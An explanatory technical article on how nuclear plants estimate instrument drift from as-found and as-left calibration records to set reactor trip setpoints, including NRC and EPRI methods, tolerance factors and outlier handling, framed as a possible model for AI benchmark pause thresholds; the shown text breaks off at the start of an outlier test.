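# Estimating instrument drift from as-found and as-left calibration records in nuclear plants, and what would correspond to it for AI trigger metrics

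## Trip setpoints, drift and the calibration record

A nuclear power reactor has a protection system that shuts it down automatically when a measured quantity, such as the pressure of the cooling water, reaches a preset value. Between calibrations, the output of an instrument in that system can change even though neither the measured quantity nor the surroundings have changed, which engineers call drift. Plants allow for drift by setting the shutdown to trigger a little early. To decide how early, they use their calibration records, in which technicians note what each instrument read before any adjustment (the as-found value) and afterwards (the as-left value). Plant owners also use these records to argue that they can safely calibrate less often.

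A threshold for pausing AI development, such as a benchmark score at which a company must stop training, also depends on a measurement, and the meaning of the score can shift while the threshold stays the same. People who design such thresholds might study the nuclear practice, a long and well-documented attempt to measure that kind of shift and leave room for it.

### The protection channel

A channel is one measuring chain, from the sensor to the device that signals for a shutdown. It begins with a transmitter, which turns a physical quantity such as pressure, level or flow into an electrical signal. The signal goes to a bistable, called a trip unit in some plants, which switches between two output states when the signal passes a set value called the trip setpoint.

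One channel cannot normally shut down the reactor by itself. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Reactor Trip System (RTS) Instrumentation* (2004) describes a design in which each quantity generally has three or four channels, and the reactor trips when two of them trip. Breakers then cut the power to the control rod drives, and the rods fall into the core.

Engineers usually state instrument errors in percent of span, which is the difference between the top and bottom of the instrument's calibrated range. A pressure transmitter calibrated from 1,500 to 2,500 pounds per square inch has a span of 1,000, so an error of 1 percent of span is 10 pounds per square inch.

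### From the analytical limit down to the setpoint

Every reactor license includes technical specifications, the binding limits within which the owner must run the plant. *Technical specifications*, a federal rule in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), requires these to include safety limits, which protect the physical barriers that hold back radioactivity. The owner must choose the automatic protection system's settings so that it corrects an abnormal situation before the plant exceeds a safety limit.

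In a hypothetical plant, one channel trips the reactor on high pressure. The analysis of the worst pressure surges assumes that the trip comes no later than when the true pressure reaches 90 percent of span, which is the analytical limit. The plant could set the bistable at 90 percent only if its instruments were perfect. *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), an NRC draft guide, gives the reason in a one-line equation: the actual trip point equals the measured setpoint plus an unknown error. Technicians choose the setpoint and can check it, but nobody can know the actual trip point exactly, because every measurement of it adds its own error.

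Suppose the engineers reserve 2 percent of span for the inaccuracy of the test equipment and for errors that a test under normal plant conditions would not reveal, such as the effect of hot steam around the transmitter during an accident. They reserve another 1 percent for drift between calibrations. The total is 3 percent, so they put the setpoint at 87.

| Percent of span | What lies there in the invented example |
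|---|---|
| 90 | Analytical limit |
| 88 | Allowable value |
| 87 | Trip setpoint |
| about 73 | Normal operating pressure |

The reserve for drift is easy to overlook because the channel has not yet drifted on the day of calibration. If a plant leaves the reserve out and sets the bistable at 88, the channel still passes its test. But if it drifts upward by 1 percent over the next two years and an accident adds the other 2 percent, the reactor trips at a true pressure of 91, later than the analysts assumed. With the setpoint at 87, the same drift and accident produce a trip at 90.

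The allowable value, 88 in the example, is the highest trip point at which a tested channel still counts as operable, meaning able to do its safety job. If technicians find the channel tripping at 87.6, the calculation already covers the drift, and they reset it to 87. If they find it tripping at 88.3, too little room remains for the accident errors, and the plant must declare the channel inoperable and take the action its technical specifications prescribe. A channel found at 85.5 would not trip late, but a shift that large is odd, so plants also keep a two-sided band, the as-found tolerance, to catch such cases.

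A plant could avoid much of this trouble by setting the trip far lower, for example at 80, but ordinary pressure fluctuations would then reach the setpoint more often and cause needless shutdowns. Where the full allowance leaves too little room for normal operation, the NRC draft proposes better instruments, more accurate test equipment or shorter calibration intervals, and it strongly advises against narrowing the gap.

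In real calculations, engineers usually combine independent random errors by the square root of the sum of the squares instead of adding them as in the example, because such errors seldom all reach their worst values together. For allowances of 2 and 1 percent, that gives √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2 percent, and a setpoint of 87.8 instead of 87. But an allowable value of 88 would then be only 0.2 percent above the setpoint, and ordinary drift would carry the channel past it. A plant that wants room for the full 1 percent of drift below that allowable value still needs a setpoint of 87. The 2014 draft therefore treats the position of the allowable value as dependent on the plant's method.

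### One calibration visit

In its 2021 model specifications for Westinghouse plants, the NRC defines a channel calibration as the adjustment, "as necessary", of a channel's output so that it responds with the required accuracy to known values of the quantity it monitors. The calibration covers every device in the channel, including the sensor. In a narrower check, the channel operational test, technicians inject a signal as close to the sensor as practicable to verify the setpoints.

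Technicians begin the calibration visit by taking the channel out of service, while the other channels for the same quantity continue to protect the reactor. To test a transmitter, they apply known pressures, for example at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of span, and record the output at each. To test a bistable, they slowly raise a simulated signal and record the value at which the device trips.

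The technicians must record these first readings, called the as-found values, before they adjust anything. *Instrument Performance Monitoring and Drift Trending and Analysis* (Bryant, 2013), an engineering standard for the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi, defines the as-found value as the condition of a channel after a period of operation and before recalibration.

Next the technicians compare the readings with the limits and adjust the instrument if necessary. They apply the known inputs again and record the as-left values. If they made no adjustment, the as-found values can also serve as the as-left values. Each as-left value has to fall within a narrow band around its target. At Grand Gulf, Bryant recommends making that band equal to the instrument's reference accuracy, its error limit under specified operating conditions. An instrument in good condition should meet it easily. If technicians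 cannot bring an instrument inside the band, they report it and the plant repairs or replaces it. Otherwise they return the channel to service.

Both numbers are necessary because drift happens between visits. It has to be worked out from the as-left value of one visit and the as-found value of the next. Here is an invented record for the bistable in the example, in percent of span:

| Visit | As found | As left | Change since the last visit |
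|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 87.3 | 87.1 | unknown |
| 2024 | 87.6 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| 2026 | 87.4 | 87.0 | +0.4 |

Comparing each as-found value with the previous as-left value shows that the bistable drifted upward in both intervals, by nearly half a percent each time. The as-found column alone shows the setpoint rising by 0.3 and then falling by 0.2, which might suggest that the drift has no consistent direction. The as-left column alone suggests that the instrument hardly moves. Each difference between as-found and as-left values also includes the errors of two separate calibrations, so it doesn't measure drift alone.

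A technician who adjusts an instrument before recording its as-found reading permanently loses the evidence of drift over the whole interval. Trade practice outside the nuclear industry is also to record first. In Control Global's *How to Calibrate Pressure Instruments*, a calibration specialist warns against trimming an instrument and retesting it in a way that overwrites the first result. The specialist says that ten years of data can show a plant whether a transmitter is drifting up, drifting down, holding steady or in need of adjustment every time.

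### The surveillance interval and the 25 percent grace period

The surveillance interval is the longest time a plant's license allows between required tests or calibrations. It can be a few weeks for some channels, but for the transmitters discussed here it usually matches the refueling cycle, because the plant is already shut down for refueling.

Most calibration checks find nothing wrong. Ramuhalli, Muhlheim and colleagues, in *A Methodology for Online Sensor Recalibration*, cite studies in which more than 90 percent of sensors stayed within their calibration specifications over a cycle of about 18 months. They say a typical plant has between 100 and 2,400 sensors, and technicians check them by hand. The checks also expose staff to radiation and can damage the sensors, according to *Online Sensor Calibration Assessment in Nuclear Power Systems*. Owners therefore have good reasons besides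 longer-lasting fuel to want more time between calibrations.

Technical specifications let a plant extend any surveillance interval by 25 percent to fit the work into its schedule or wait for suitable conditions. An 18-month interval can thus last 22.5 months, and a 24-month interval 30 months. The NRC letter *Changes in Technical Specification Surveillance Intervals to Accommodate a 24-Month Fuel Cycle* (1991) gives these figures and requires owners who want the 24-month interval to address drift.

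A second restriction used to limit any three consecutive intervals to a combined 3.25 times the nominal interval, which gave a plant on an 18-month schedule 58.5 months for three calibrations. Using the full extension every time would have taken 67.5 months. Partlow (1989), in *Line-Item Improvements in Technical Specifications*, invited all reactor owners to apply to have this limit removed. NRC staff had been granting exceptions routinely, since the alternative was to shut down a reactor just to test it. They also judged that delaying a test can be safer when the plant is in a transient or when other safety equipment is out of service.

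The staff warned owners against using the extension repeatedly as a convenience, but the warning covers only surveillances done outside refueling outages. Intervals of 30 months may well recur for a calibration tied to refueling, so the drift allowance has to cover them. If 1 percent of span is right for 24 months and drift grows in proportion to time, the plant needs 1.25 percent for 30 months.

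### How drift became a regulatory matter

Instrument makers and users were discussing the problem by 1975, when the Instrument Society of America (ISA, now the International Society of Automation) set up a subcommittee on setpoint drift. The figures that got the regulator involved came a few years later. Plant owners must send the NRC a licensee event report when certain things go wrong, which then included finding an instrument beyond its limit in the technical specifications. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Minutes of the Evaluation of Licensee Event Reports Subcommittee Meeting* (1979) record that a group of the NRC's outside advisers met in February 1979 to plan a review of all licensee event reports from 1976 to 1978.

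*Licensee Event Reports* (Lipinski, 1979), a letter from Argonne National Laboratory, lists the number of setpoint drift reports by plant. Drift accounted for 264 of 5,032 reports from pressurized-water reactors, in which the water around the core stays liquid under high pressure, and 511 of 3,799 from boiling-water reactors. The combined 775 drift reports over three years, about 258 a year, were a little under 9 percent of the total. The share varied widely among plants. Nine Mile Point had 53 drift reports among 129, while Robinson 2 had none among 85.

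However, such a count doesn't separate poor instruments from sound ones that crossed the limit because the plant had set it too close to the setpoint. The reviewers proposed repairing and recalibrating failed components, and widening the margin where the inaccuracy was inherent in the instrument.

The NRC treated drift as a generic issue, its term for a safety question that concerns many plants. The NRC's *Issue 3* puts the share of reports at 10 percent. The staff did not try to calculate the danger, because drift would enter into every accident analysis at once, but they judged it very small for three reasons. Safety instruments are redundant and diverse. Most of the measured quantities change fast in a serious accident, so a misplaced setpoint delays the trip only briefly. For example, if pressure climbs by 5 percent of span each second, an error of 1 percent delays the trip by a fifth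 of a second. Regular testing also finds and corrects drift.

The argument from redundancy is the weakest of these, as the NRC staff conceded. Redundant instruments are identical and work under the same conditions, so they may well drift together. The review had not counted how often they did. Instruments that measure a different quantity offer better protection. The argument from regular testing holds only if the tests are frequent enough, and a longer surveillance interval makes that less certain.

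The issue closed in 1986 without new requirements. ISA had drafted a setpoint standard, 67.04, and in February of that year the NRC endorsed the standard's 1982 edition in Revision 2 of Regulatory Guide 1.105. A regulatory guide describes a method that NRC staff will accept, but plant owners may propose another. Revision 3 followed in 1999. The current Revision 4, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), endorses the 2018 edition.

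Other problems had emerged by then. According to the NRC, many older plants had set their allowable values without a consistent, formal analysis of how the instruments would perform. When owners did the calculations, they found conflicts with the setpoints in their own calibration procedures. NRC staff and industry had also argued over how to extend a manufacturer's drift figure to a longer period. If a transmitter may drift 0.25 percent of span in 6 months, adding the figures for four such periods gives 1 percent over 24 months, while taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives 0.5 percent.

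Under the 2018 edition of the standard, engineers must choose an estimate of each random error that covers the error with 95 percent probability at 95 percent confidence. If they have too little data for that, they must set a bounding value and document their grounds for it. Earlier editions set no criterion for the size of these estimates.

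## What past calibration differences measure and what bound on drift they support

To estimate drift from old records, engineers start with a subtraction:

difference = current as-found value − previous as-left value

For the invented bistable above, this difference was +0.5 percent of span in 2024. Engineers collect a few dozen such differences and calculate a range that should contain nearly all of them, including future ones. They can then use that range as the drift allowance in a setpoint calculation.

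Russomanno, Basu and Rennick, in *Calculation of Instrument Loop Errors in Special Safety Systems of CANDU Reactors*, reproduce some real records from the Bruce plants in Ontario. One transmitter there has an output of 4 to 20 milliamperes, so its span is 16, and technicians test it at five inputs. Two of its intervals looked like this:

| Test input (percent of span) | Left 1985 (mA) | Found 1991 (mA) | Difference (percent of span) | Left 1991 (mA) | Found 1993 (mA) | Difference (percent of span) |
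|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.18 | +1.1 | 4.00 | 3.86 | −0.9 |
| 25 | 8.00 | 8.17 | +1.1 | 7.97 | 7.87 | −0.6 |
| 50 | 12.00 | 12.16 | +1.0 | 11.96 | 11.86 | −0.6 |
| 75 | 16.01 | 16.16 | +0.9 | 15.95 | 15.88 | −0.4 |
| 100 | 20.00 | 20.15 | +0.9 | 19.96 | 19.90 | −0.4 |

The output rose by about 1 percent of span in nearly six years, then fell by about half a percent in a little over two.

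### The EPRI guideline and the NRC status report

U.S. plant owners share a guide to this kind of analysis, *Guidelines for Instrument Calibration Extension/Reduction Programs*, which the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) published in March 1994 as report TR-103335. NRC staff reviewed it and sent EPRI a status report in December 1997 that accepted many of the methods and objected to others. EPRI issued Revision 1 in October 1998, but the staff still had not approved it a year later.

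Plant owners who wanted to use the guide therefore answered the status report themselves. FENOC's *Response to Request for Additional Information Related to a License Amendment* (2000) quotes the NRC's objections one by one and gives the company's answers for the Perry plant in Ohio. Indiana Michigan Power's *License Amendment Request* (2004) includes a 40-page drift analysis guide for the two D.C. Cook reactors that closely follows Revision 1.

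There is now a Revision 2, numbered 3002002556. EPRI's *Extend Calibration Intervals Using Historical Calibration Data* (2020) cites it to define drift as the difference between the current as-found setting and the previous as-left setting. EPRI estimates that extending the intervals, including license changes, costs $1 million to $5 million per reactor and saves about 2,000 hours of labor a year.

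### What the difference contains besides drift

EPRI's definition is convenient, but it ignores the errors of the two calibrations. If the error was e₁ at the as-left reading and e₂ at the as-found reading, then

difference = drift + e₂ − e₁

Indiana Michigan Power says that the main things that can contribute to those errors are the accuracy of the calibration itself and the error of the test equipment. Others are variation between technicians, a change in room temperature or power supply, the effects of radiation, humidity or vibration, and faulty installation. The company calls the statistical result "analyzed drift" because it covers all of these.

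An error that stays the same at both visits cancels out. If a test gauge always reads 0.2 percent high, the differences do not show it at all. Errors that vary from visit to visit add to the spread. If they are independent of each other and of the drift, then

(spread of differences)² = (spread of drift)² + 2 × (spread of calibration error)²

where spread means the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far values scatter around their average. Suppose the error of one calibration has a standard deviation of 0.30 percent of span, and true drift over 18 months has one of 0.20. The differences then have a standard deviation of √(0.20² + 2 × 0.30²), or 0.47. A plant that uses this figure for drift allows more than twice as much as drift alone requires.

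The same arithmetic shows how an increase in drift can go unnoticed. If the standard deviation of the drift rises by a quarter, from 0.20 to 0.25, the standard deviation of the differences rises by only 5 percent, from 0.47 to 0.49. With 30 records, chance alone typically moves a calculated standard deviation by about 13 percent. An analyst would not notice the increase, and might conclude that the instruments do not drift more over longer intervals.

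In the status report, NRC staff accepted that the other errors may be hard to separate from drift, but did not consider that enough reason to include them all in the drift allowance. They also wrote that combining them could hide an increase in drift over time. FENOC replied that as-found and as-left data cannot be separated into their parts, and that the raw values give the most reliable picture of the calibration process as a whole. Russomanno and colleagues had also left the errors combined because they concluded that separating them would not make the result more accurate.

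The owners are right that a plant cannot separate drift from the other errors using only the as-found and as-left readings. It would need another measurement, such as a repeat calibration within the hour by a different technician with a different gauge. The instrument would have had no time to drift, so any differences would come only from calibration error. Leaving the other errors in is cautious when setting the size of the allowance, but a failure to find growth in the combined figure is weak evidence that drift does not grow.

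The extra errors also matter when engineers compare their result with a manufacturer's specification. For a set of level transmitters at Bruce, Russomanno and colleagues calculated a random error of 1.66 percent of span from field data, against 1.00 percent from the manufacturer's figures. For a set of isolation amplifiers the two figures were 2.18 and 0.52 percent, while for some of the indicators the field error was smaller than the manufacturer's. They suggested that test equipment could account for much of the excess, because it did not meet the industry practice of being four times as accurate as the instruments. Their own numbers give this limited support. They put the test equipment error for the transmitters at 0.43 percent, and even if it entered the total three times, once in each of the two readings and once as a separate term, removing it would only lower the 1.66 percent to about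 1.49. The instruments may also perform worse in the plant than the manufacturer expected, or the manufacturer's figure may be less strict than it looks. Manufacturers often don't state the confidence level of their figures, and the Bruce team had to assume one.

In a setpoint calculation, engineers must avoid counting the same error twice. The invented plant above reserved 1 percent of span for drift and kept a separate allowance for test equipment. If it replaced the 1 percent with a figure from calibration differences, it would count test equipment error twice, because those differences already include it. Indiana Michigan Power compares analyzed drift with the combined allowance for drift, calibration accuracy and test equipment. If the existing allowance is large enough, the calculation stays as it is. Otherwise, the engineers may insert the new figure and set the three old terms to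 zero. They keep a separate allowance for temperature because nobody can tell how much of its effect is already in the data, though some probably is.

### Other ways to take the difference

Indiana Michigan Power considered four methods of estimating drift at its Cook plant and chose the plain as-found minus as-left difference as the most representative of the data. The other methods are useful when records are incomplete or when several readings come from the same test.

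An engineer can subtract the target setting instead of the previous as-left value. For the bistable above, the 2024 result would be 87.6 − 87.0, or 0.6 instead of 0.5. The extra 0.1 is the amount by which technicians had left the setpoint off target in 2022. This method also works when the previous as-left value is missing, so the 2022 reading of 87.3 now gives a difference of 0.3. However, the result includes the technicians' setting error as well as everything else.

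FENOC used a worst-case analysis, which considers only the largest differences, for instruments with too few records for even simple statistics. If the largest change on record was within the existing allowance, the company took that as its limit for drift over one cycle. The largest of four or five values may be well below the largest change the instrument will show in the next twenty years, so this limit is cautious only compared with the average of those few values. NRC staff accepted both methods because they produce higher estimates of drift than the plain difference.

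For an instrument with several test inputs, engineers can also combine the readings from one calibration into a single value. The staff preferred this in some cases, provided that the value represents the part of the range that matters, which for a transmitter that trips the reactor is the region near the trip setpoint.

### From the differences to a bound

Take 30 differences, each from a separate calibration interval, after removing any that reflect a broken instrument or a recording mistake. Engineers first calculate the mean, x̄, and the standard deviation:

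s = √[Σ(x − x̄)² / (n − 1)]

where x is each difference and n is the number of them. In this invented case the mean is zero and the standard deviation is 0.40 percent of span.

If the differences follow a normal distribution, 95 percent of them lie within 1.960 standard deviations of the mean, which would give a bound of 0.78 percent. But that bound would be correct only if 0.40 percent were the exact standard deviation of all the differences these instruments have produced or will ever produce. The 30 records are a sample, and they may vary less than the full set does.

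The 95/95 tolerance interval allows for that possibility. Among samples of 30 from a normal population, one in twenty has a standard deviation below 78 percent of the true one. To be protected in the other nineteen cases, engineers divide 1.960 by 0.78, which gives 2.51. The sample mean is also uncertain, and a standard approximation allows for this by multiplying by √(1 + 1/n), here 1.017. The result is 2.55. The tables that engineers use give 2.549 for 30 records. This number is the tolerance factor, k, and the range is

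x̄ ± k × s = 0 ± 2.549 × 0.40 = ±1.02 percent of span

The two 95s are the confidence level and the share of the population covered. If many engineers each drew 30 records from the same population and calculated a range this way, about 95 percent of the ranges would contain at least 95 percent of the population. Up to one difference in twenty may still lie outside a range that meets this standard. The bound applies only to calibration intervals about as long as those in the records.

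The factor falls quickly at first as records accumulate, and then slowly. These values of k come from Indiana Michigan Power:

| Independent records | k | Bound if the standard deviation is 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.674 | 15.07 |
| 5 | 5.079 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 3.379 | 1.35 |
| 20 | 2.752 | 1.10 |
| 30 | 2.549 | 1.02 |
| 50 | 2.379 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 2.233 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 2.036 | 0.81 |
| no limit | 1.960 | 0.78 |

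The method is useless with two records, because two numbers can easily be close together by chance. Indiana Michigan Power requires at least 30 differences unless the engineer gives further justification, and advises against any analysis with fewer than 20. Going from 30 to 100 records tightens the bound by about an eighth.

Some engineers leave out the correction for sample size. Russomanno and colleagues had more than 100 values in every sample and multiplied the standard deviation by 2, or by 1.645 where the measured quantity approaches the setpoint from one side only. With 100 records, a factor of 2 gives a two-sided range about 10 percent narrower than the 95/95 factor.

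### Pooling instruments

A transmitter calibrated every 24 months would take 60 years to produce 30 differences. Engineers therefore pool records from instruments that should behave alike, and have to decide how similar those instruments must be.

Engineers normally begin by grouping instruments by manufacturer and model. Indiana Michigan Power advises against mixing transmitters from Rosemount and Foxboro, whose devices work on different principles. Two instruments of the same model can still behave differently if one covers 0 to 5 pounds per square inch and the other 0 to 3,000, so engineers compare ranges before combining them. They also consider what the instruments do and how technicians test them. If technicians calibrate half of a group in summer at 90°F and the other half in winter at 40°F, the temperature difference alone may cause the two halves to show different changes. NRC staff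 added that a new manufacturing method, sensor design or quality assurance program can be a reason to separate instruments of the same model.

A pool that is too broad can hide a poor instrument. Suppose that 20 of the 30 records come from a model whose differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 percent of span, and 10 come from a model with a standard deviation of 0.8 percent. The pool has a standard deviation of about 0.49 percent and a bound of 1.25 percent. This bound is far larger than necessary for the better model, but about 12 percent of the poorer model's differences would exceed it.

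To check whether two groups belong together, engineers compare their means with Welch's t-test, a version of Student's t-test that does not assume equal spreads:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Say that each group has 20 records, with means of +0.10 and −0.05 and standard deviations of 0.40 and 0.50. The gap between the means is 0.15, and the denominator is 0.143, so t is 1.05. The engineers compare this with a critical value, which depends on a number called the degrees of freedom. Welch's test has its own formula for that number:

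df = (s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)² / [(s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1)]

Here the formula gives 36 degrees of freedom, for which the critical value at the 5 percent level is 2.03. Since the t of 1.05 is smaller, the test gives no reason to keep the groups apart. NRC reviewers noticed that FENOC had left the second formula out of its application. The company replied that it had used the formula in its spreadsheets and supplied it. One step in the Cook guide reverses the criterion, allowing engineers to combine groups when t is larger than the critical value. The guide's example compares a t of 0.703 with a critical value of 0.485, but a two-sided critical value at the 5 percent level is never below 1.96.

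Even a correct t-test compares only the means, so it would not separate the good and poor models in the example above if both had a mean near zero. Engineers have to compare the variances as well to tell such models apart. With few records, the test also misses real differences between means. Indiana Michigan Power lets engineering judgment override the t-test, so its engineers combine the groups if a difference between them has no plausible engineering explanation.

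Groups that differ only in how often technicians calibrate them need particular care. Suppose one set of trip units is calibrated every three months and its differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, while an identical set calibrated every 18 months has 0.5. A statistical test would show that these are different populations, but the likely reason is that drift grows with time. An engineer who splits the groups loses the comparison that would have revealed this growth. FENOC kept such groups together for the same reason, even where the t-test pointed to separate populations. NRC staff also worried that small groups in general reduce the power of the tests to find real trends.

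Engineers can also distort a pool by choosing which records go into it. The staff accepted using less than all the applicable data only when there was too much to collect at reasonable cost or when readings depended on one another. In the first case, they wanted a computer to select records at random. FENOC could not devise a sampling scheme that was both random and representative, so it used every record from the latest 90 months, a period it considered representative of the plant's operation. That still excluded older records, although according to the earlier status report, age alone is no reason to leave data out of a study of drift over time. Indiana Michigan Power permits enlarging a pool with records from other plants but does not recommend it, because those plants may use different procedures and test equipment.

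### Why five readings count as one record

The Bruce transmitter in the first table has five differences for each interval. In the first interval all five are positive and close to 1 percent, and in the second all five are negative. In each interval, the change at 50 percent of span predicts the other four fairly well, so the ten differences contain little more information than two.

Treating the ten readings from two calibrations as ten independent records would make the bound much too small, because k is 3.379 for ten records and 37.674 for two. In a more realistic case, a plant has ten calibrations with five readings each and a standard deviation of 0.40 percent. Counting 50 records gives a k of 2.379 and a bound of 0.95 percent, while counting ten gives a k of 3.379 and a bound of 1.35 percent. The mistake matters less for large samples. Counting 100 calibrations as 500 records lowers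 k only from 2.233 to 2.070.

NRC staff therefore asked owners to divide the number of readings by five, or by nine where technicians test the instrument going up the range and then back down. FENOC found that readings within one calibration usually depended on each other, but that calibrations of the same instrument on different dates did not. It took its statistics from the worst test input, or from the worst of those nearest the setpoint, and chose k according to the number of calibrations. Indiana Michigan Power also normally uses the worst input, which it defines as the one where the size of the mean plus two standard deviations is largest. Each calibration of a bistable gives a single trip value, so there are no other readings in that calibration for it to depend on.

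Errors can also be correlated across separate instruments. If a technician calibrates twelve transmitters in one outage with a gauge that reads 0.2 percent high, all twelve records contain the same error, so they provide less information than twelve independent records would. The NRC asked owners to look for such common causes, including shared equipment, personnel and conditions. FENOC looked only where a single factor seemed to have pushed several instruments out of tolerance. It argued that the test equipment's effect is small and random because the plant calibrates that equipment more often than most of the instruments, and that training prevents technicians from biasing readings in one direction. These expectations are reasonable, but the company had not tested them. Sorting the differences by gauge and by date would be a simple check.

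### When the mean is not zero

If a group of instruments tends to drift in one direction, the mean of the calibration differences is not zero, and engineers treat that mean as a bias. They add the bias in full instead of combining it with the random errors by the square root of the sum of the squares.

A small mean can arise by chance, however. Indiana Michigan Power treats the mean as a bias only when its size exceeds

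t × s / √n

where t is a value from Student's distribution, close to 2 for most samples. For the 30 invented records, the limit is 2.042 × 0.40 / √30, or 0.15 percent. If their mean were +0.20 instead of zero, the engineers would add it on the upper side, for a bound of +1.22. On the lower side they would keep −1.02, since they do not let a bias reduce the allowance in the opposite direction.

The Cook guide has a larger example, with 47 transmitter records, a mean of −0.355 percent and a standard deviation of 1.150 percent. Multiplying the standard deviation by a k of 2.408 gives a random part of ±2.769 percent. The mean is added only on the negative side, so the final bounds are +2.769 and −3.124 percent. The engineers would ignore a mean of 0.100 percent.

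FENOC used the same example, and NRC reviewers noticed that its printed table gave 0.258 percent as the limit for a negligible mean, while the formula gives 0.337. The table has only a few rows and columns, so the user reads the entry for 60 records and a standard deviation of 1.00, and both of these lower the limit. The reviewers thought this made the method less cautious. FENOC answered, correctly, that a lower limit means more means count as biases, which increases the total. In its illustration, with other errors of 0.5 and 0.9 percent, a mean of 0.337 percent brings the total to 1.88 percent if it counts as a bias and 1.54 percent if it does not.

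Neither side discussed that ignoring a small mean makes the drift bound too small in the direction of that mean. If the 30 records had a mean of +0.14, just under the limit, the tolerance interval should be −0.88 to +1.16. An engineer who ignores the mean and writes ±1.02 sets the upper end 0.14 too low.

Upward drift has opposite effects in a transmitter and a bistable, so the sign of a bias needs care. On a high-pressure trip, a transmitter that drifts upward reads above the true pressure and trips the reactor early, while a bistable whose setpoint drifts upward trips it late. For a switch set at 500 pounds per square inch that acts at 510, Indiana Michigan Power records an error of −10, because the switch in effect indicates 500 when the true pressure is 510. Its engineers therefore reverse the sign of the bias for switches and bistables before using it in a setpoint calculation.

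### When the differences do not follow a normal curve

The factor k is correct only for a normal distribution. If extreme differences are more common than in a normal distribution, the range may contain less than 95 percent of the population.

Engineers use several tests to check whether the differences are normally distributed. In the chi-squared test, they sort the differences into bins, usually twelve at Cook, and compare the number in each bin with the number expected from a normal distribution. They can instead use the W test for samples under 50 and the D-prime test for larger ones, each of which produces a single figure to compare with published limits. The Cook guide requires a pass in only one test. A pass means only that the engineers found no good evidence that the population isn't normal, and such evidence is hard to find with 30 records, particularly at the extremes, where the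 bound lies.

If the data fail, Indiana Michigan Power's engineers check whether a wider normal curve would cover them. In a normal population, 95.45 percent of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean. The engineers count how many of their differences do. If the share is too small, they multiply the standard deviation by a factor large enough to raise the share to at least 95.45 percent. Suppose that only 28 of the 30 invented records, or 93.3 percent, lie within two standard deviations of the mean, and that the next one lies 2.2 standard deviations away. Multiplying the standard deviation by 1.1 brings in the 29th record, which raises the share to 96.7 percent and the bound from 1.02 to 1.12.

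This correction depends heavily on one or two records. It also fixes the count at two standard deviations but does not account for what lies farther out, where k × s falls.

These checks are needed even when the sample is large. At Bruce, the plot of the differences was visibly skewed, but Russomanno and colleagues treated the distribution as normal because the sample was large. The mean of many values tends to follow a normal curve even when the values themselves do not, but a drift bound concerns the individual values. Collecting more records from a skewed population only shows the skew more clearly.

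### Counting passes and failures

Another method does without the bell curve. Engineers choose a trial limit, for example 1 percent of span, and count how many differences exceed it. They call these failures, although the instruments may be working properly. If x of n differences fail, the estimated chance of passing is 1 − x/n. Because this is only an estimate, they also calculate a lower value that allows for chance:

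lowest likely pass rate = 1 − x/n − 1.96 × √[(x/n)(1 − x/n)/n]

*Technical Specification Surveillance Interval Extension Using Self-Diagnostics* (Muhlheim, Coles and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers turn this kind of count into a bound. They try different limits until the lowest likely pass rate, at 95 percent confidence, is at least 95 percent, then use that limit as the 95/95 bound. For example, with 300 records and 6 failures, the formula gives 98 percent minus 1.6 percentage points, or 96.4 percent, so the trial limit is good enough.

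One of two objections NRC reviewers made when the method appeared in FENOC's application was that it ignores the size of a failure. Against a limit of 1 percent, differences of 1.1 percent and 11 percent count the same, though the second could delay a reactor trip far more. A tolerance interval doesn't restrict the size of the values outside it either, but very large ones are rare if the distribution is normal. An engineer who doesn't assume normality can't rely on that, and needs to look at each failure individually.

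The other objection was that the formula relies on an approximation that is valid only with more than five failures. This rules it out for most groups of instruments. With six failures, a plant needs at least 215 records before the formula puts the lowest likely pass rate at 95 percent. With no failures, the formula breaks down because the square root is zero, which makes that rate 100 percent however few records there are. FENOC replied to both objections that it had not used the method to justify any of its extensions.

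Engineers can avoid the approximation by calculating the binomial probabilities exactly. If the true pass rate were 95 percent, the chance that all n differences pass would be 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5 percent at n = 59. A plant with 59 differences and no failures can therefore claim a 95/95 bound without assuming a distribution. With 30 differences and no failures, it can claim with 95 percent confidence only that at least about 90 percent of the population lies within the limit.

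## When an extreme reading may be left out

Engineers had already removed recording mistakes and broken instruments from the 30 invented differences. That step can change the bound more than any later calculation. Suppose the plant adds a 31st record, in which a bistable's trip point rose by 3 percent of span between two visits. The standard deviation goes from 0.40 to 0.67 percent, and the 95/95 bound from 1.02 to about 1.7 percent. Keeping a false reading makes the plant give up operating room for no reason, while deleting a genuine one may put the setpoint too close to the analytical limit.

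### Four explanations for one large difference

Suppose technicians left the bistable at 86.9 percent of span, and the next as-found value on record is 89.9. Someone may have copied 86.9 as 89.9, on the calibration sheet or in the spreadsheet, when the instrument had not drifted. If the technicians made no adjustment and the record also gives 89.9 as the as-left value, the next visit will show a fall of 3 percent of span.

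The calibration may have been faulty. If the gauge used at the second visit read 3 percent high, the trip point would seem to have risen by 3 percent, and the technicians would lower it by that amount, leaving it 3 percent too low. At the third visit, with a good gauge, they would find an apparent fall of 3 percent. Neither difference is drift, but the channel would have been wrong by 3 percent for the whole interval between those visits. A gauge that read low would have left the trip point too high, which is the dangerous direction for a high-pressure trip.

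An extreme reading may also be left out if the instrument has failed. A failing device may keep changing, respond slowly or be hard to adjust. Indiana Michigan Power warns that technicians sometimes calibrate an instrument because it has been giving erratic readings or false alarms, so the record describes a breakdown rather than normal service.

Finally, the bistable may really have drifted by 3 percent with nothing broken, and it may do so again. At Perry, FENOC counted 19 as-found values beyond the allowable value since 1990, excluding those caused by a known transmitter defect. That is 1.6 percent of about 1,160 usable calibrations. The company attributed all 19 to drift and argued that anyone using a 95/95 bound should expect a few such cases.

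Genuine drift belongs in the estimate, and the other three usually do not. But the difference is +3.0 in all four cases, so engineers can't use that number to tell them apart. They need the repair history, the gauge's own calibration record and the readings from the visits before and after.

### The extreme studentized deviate test

Engineers use a statistical test to decide which readings to investigate. They measure how far a reading lies from the mean, in standard deviations:

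t = |x − x̄| / s

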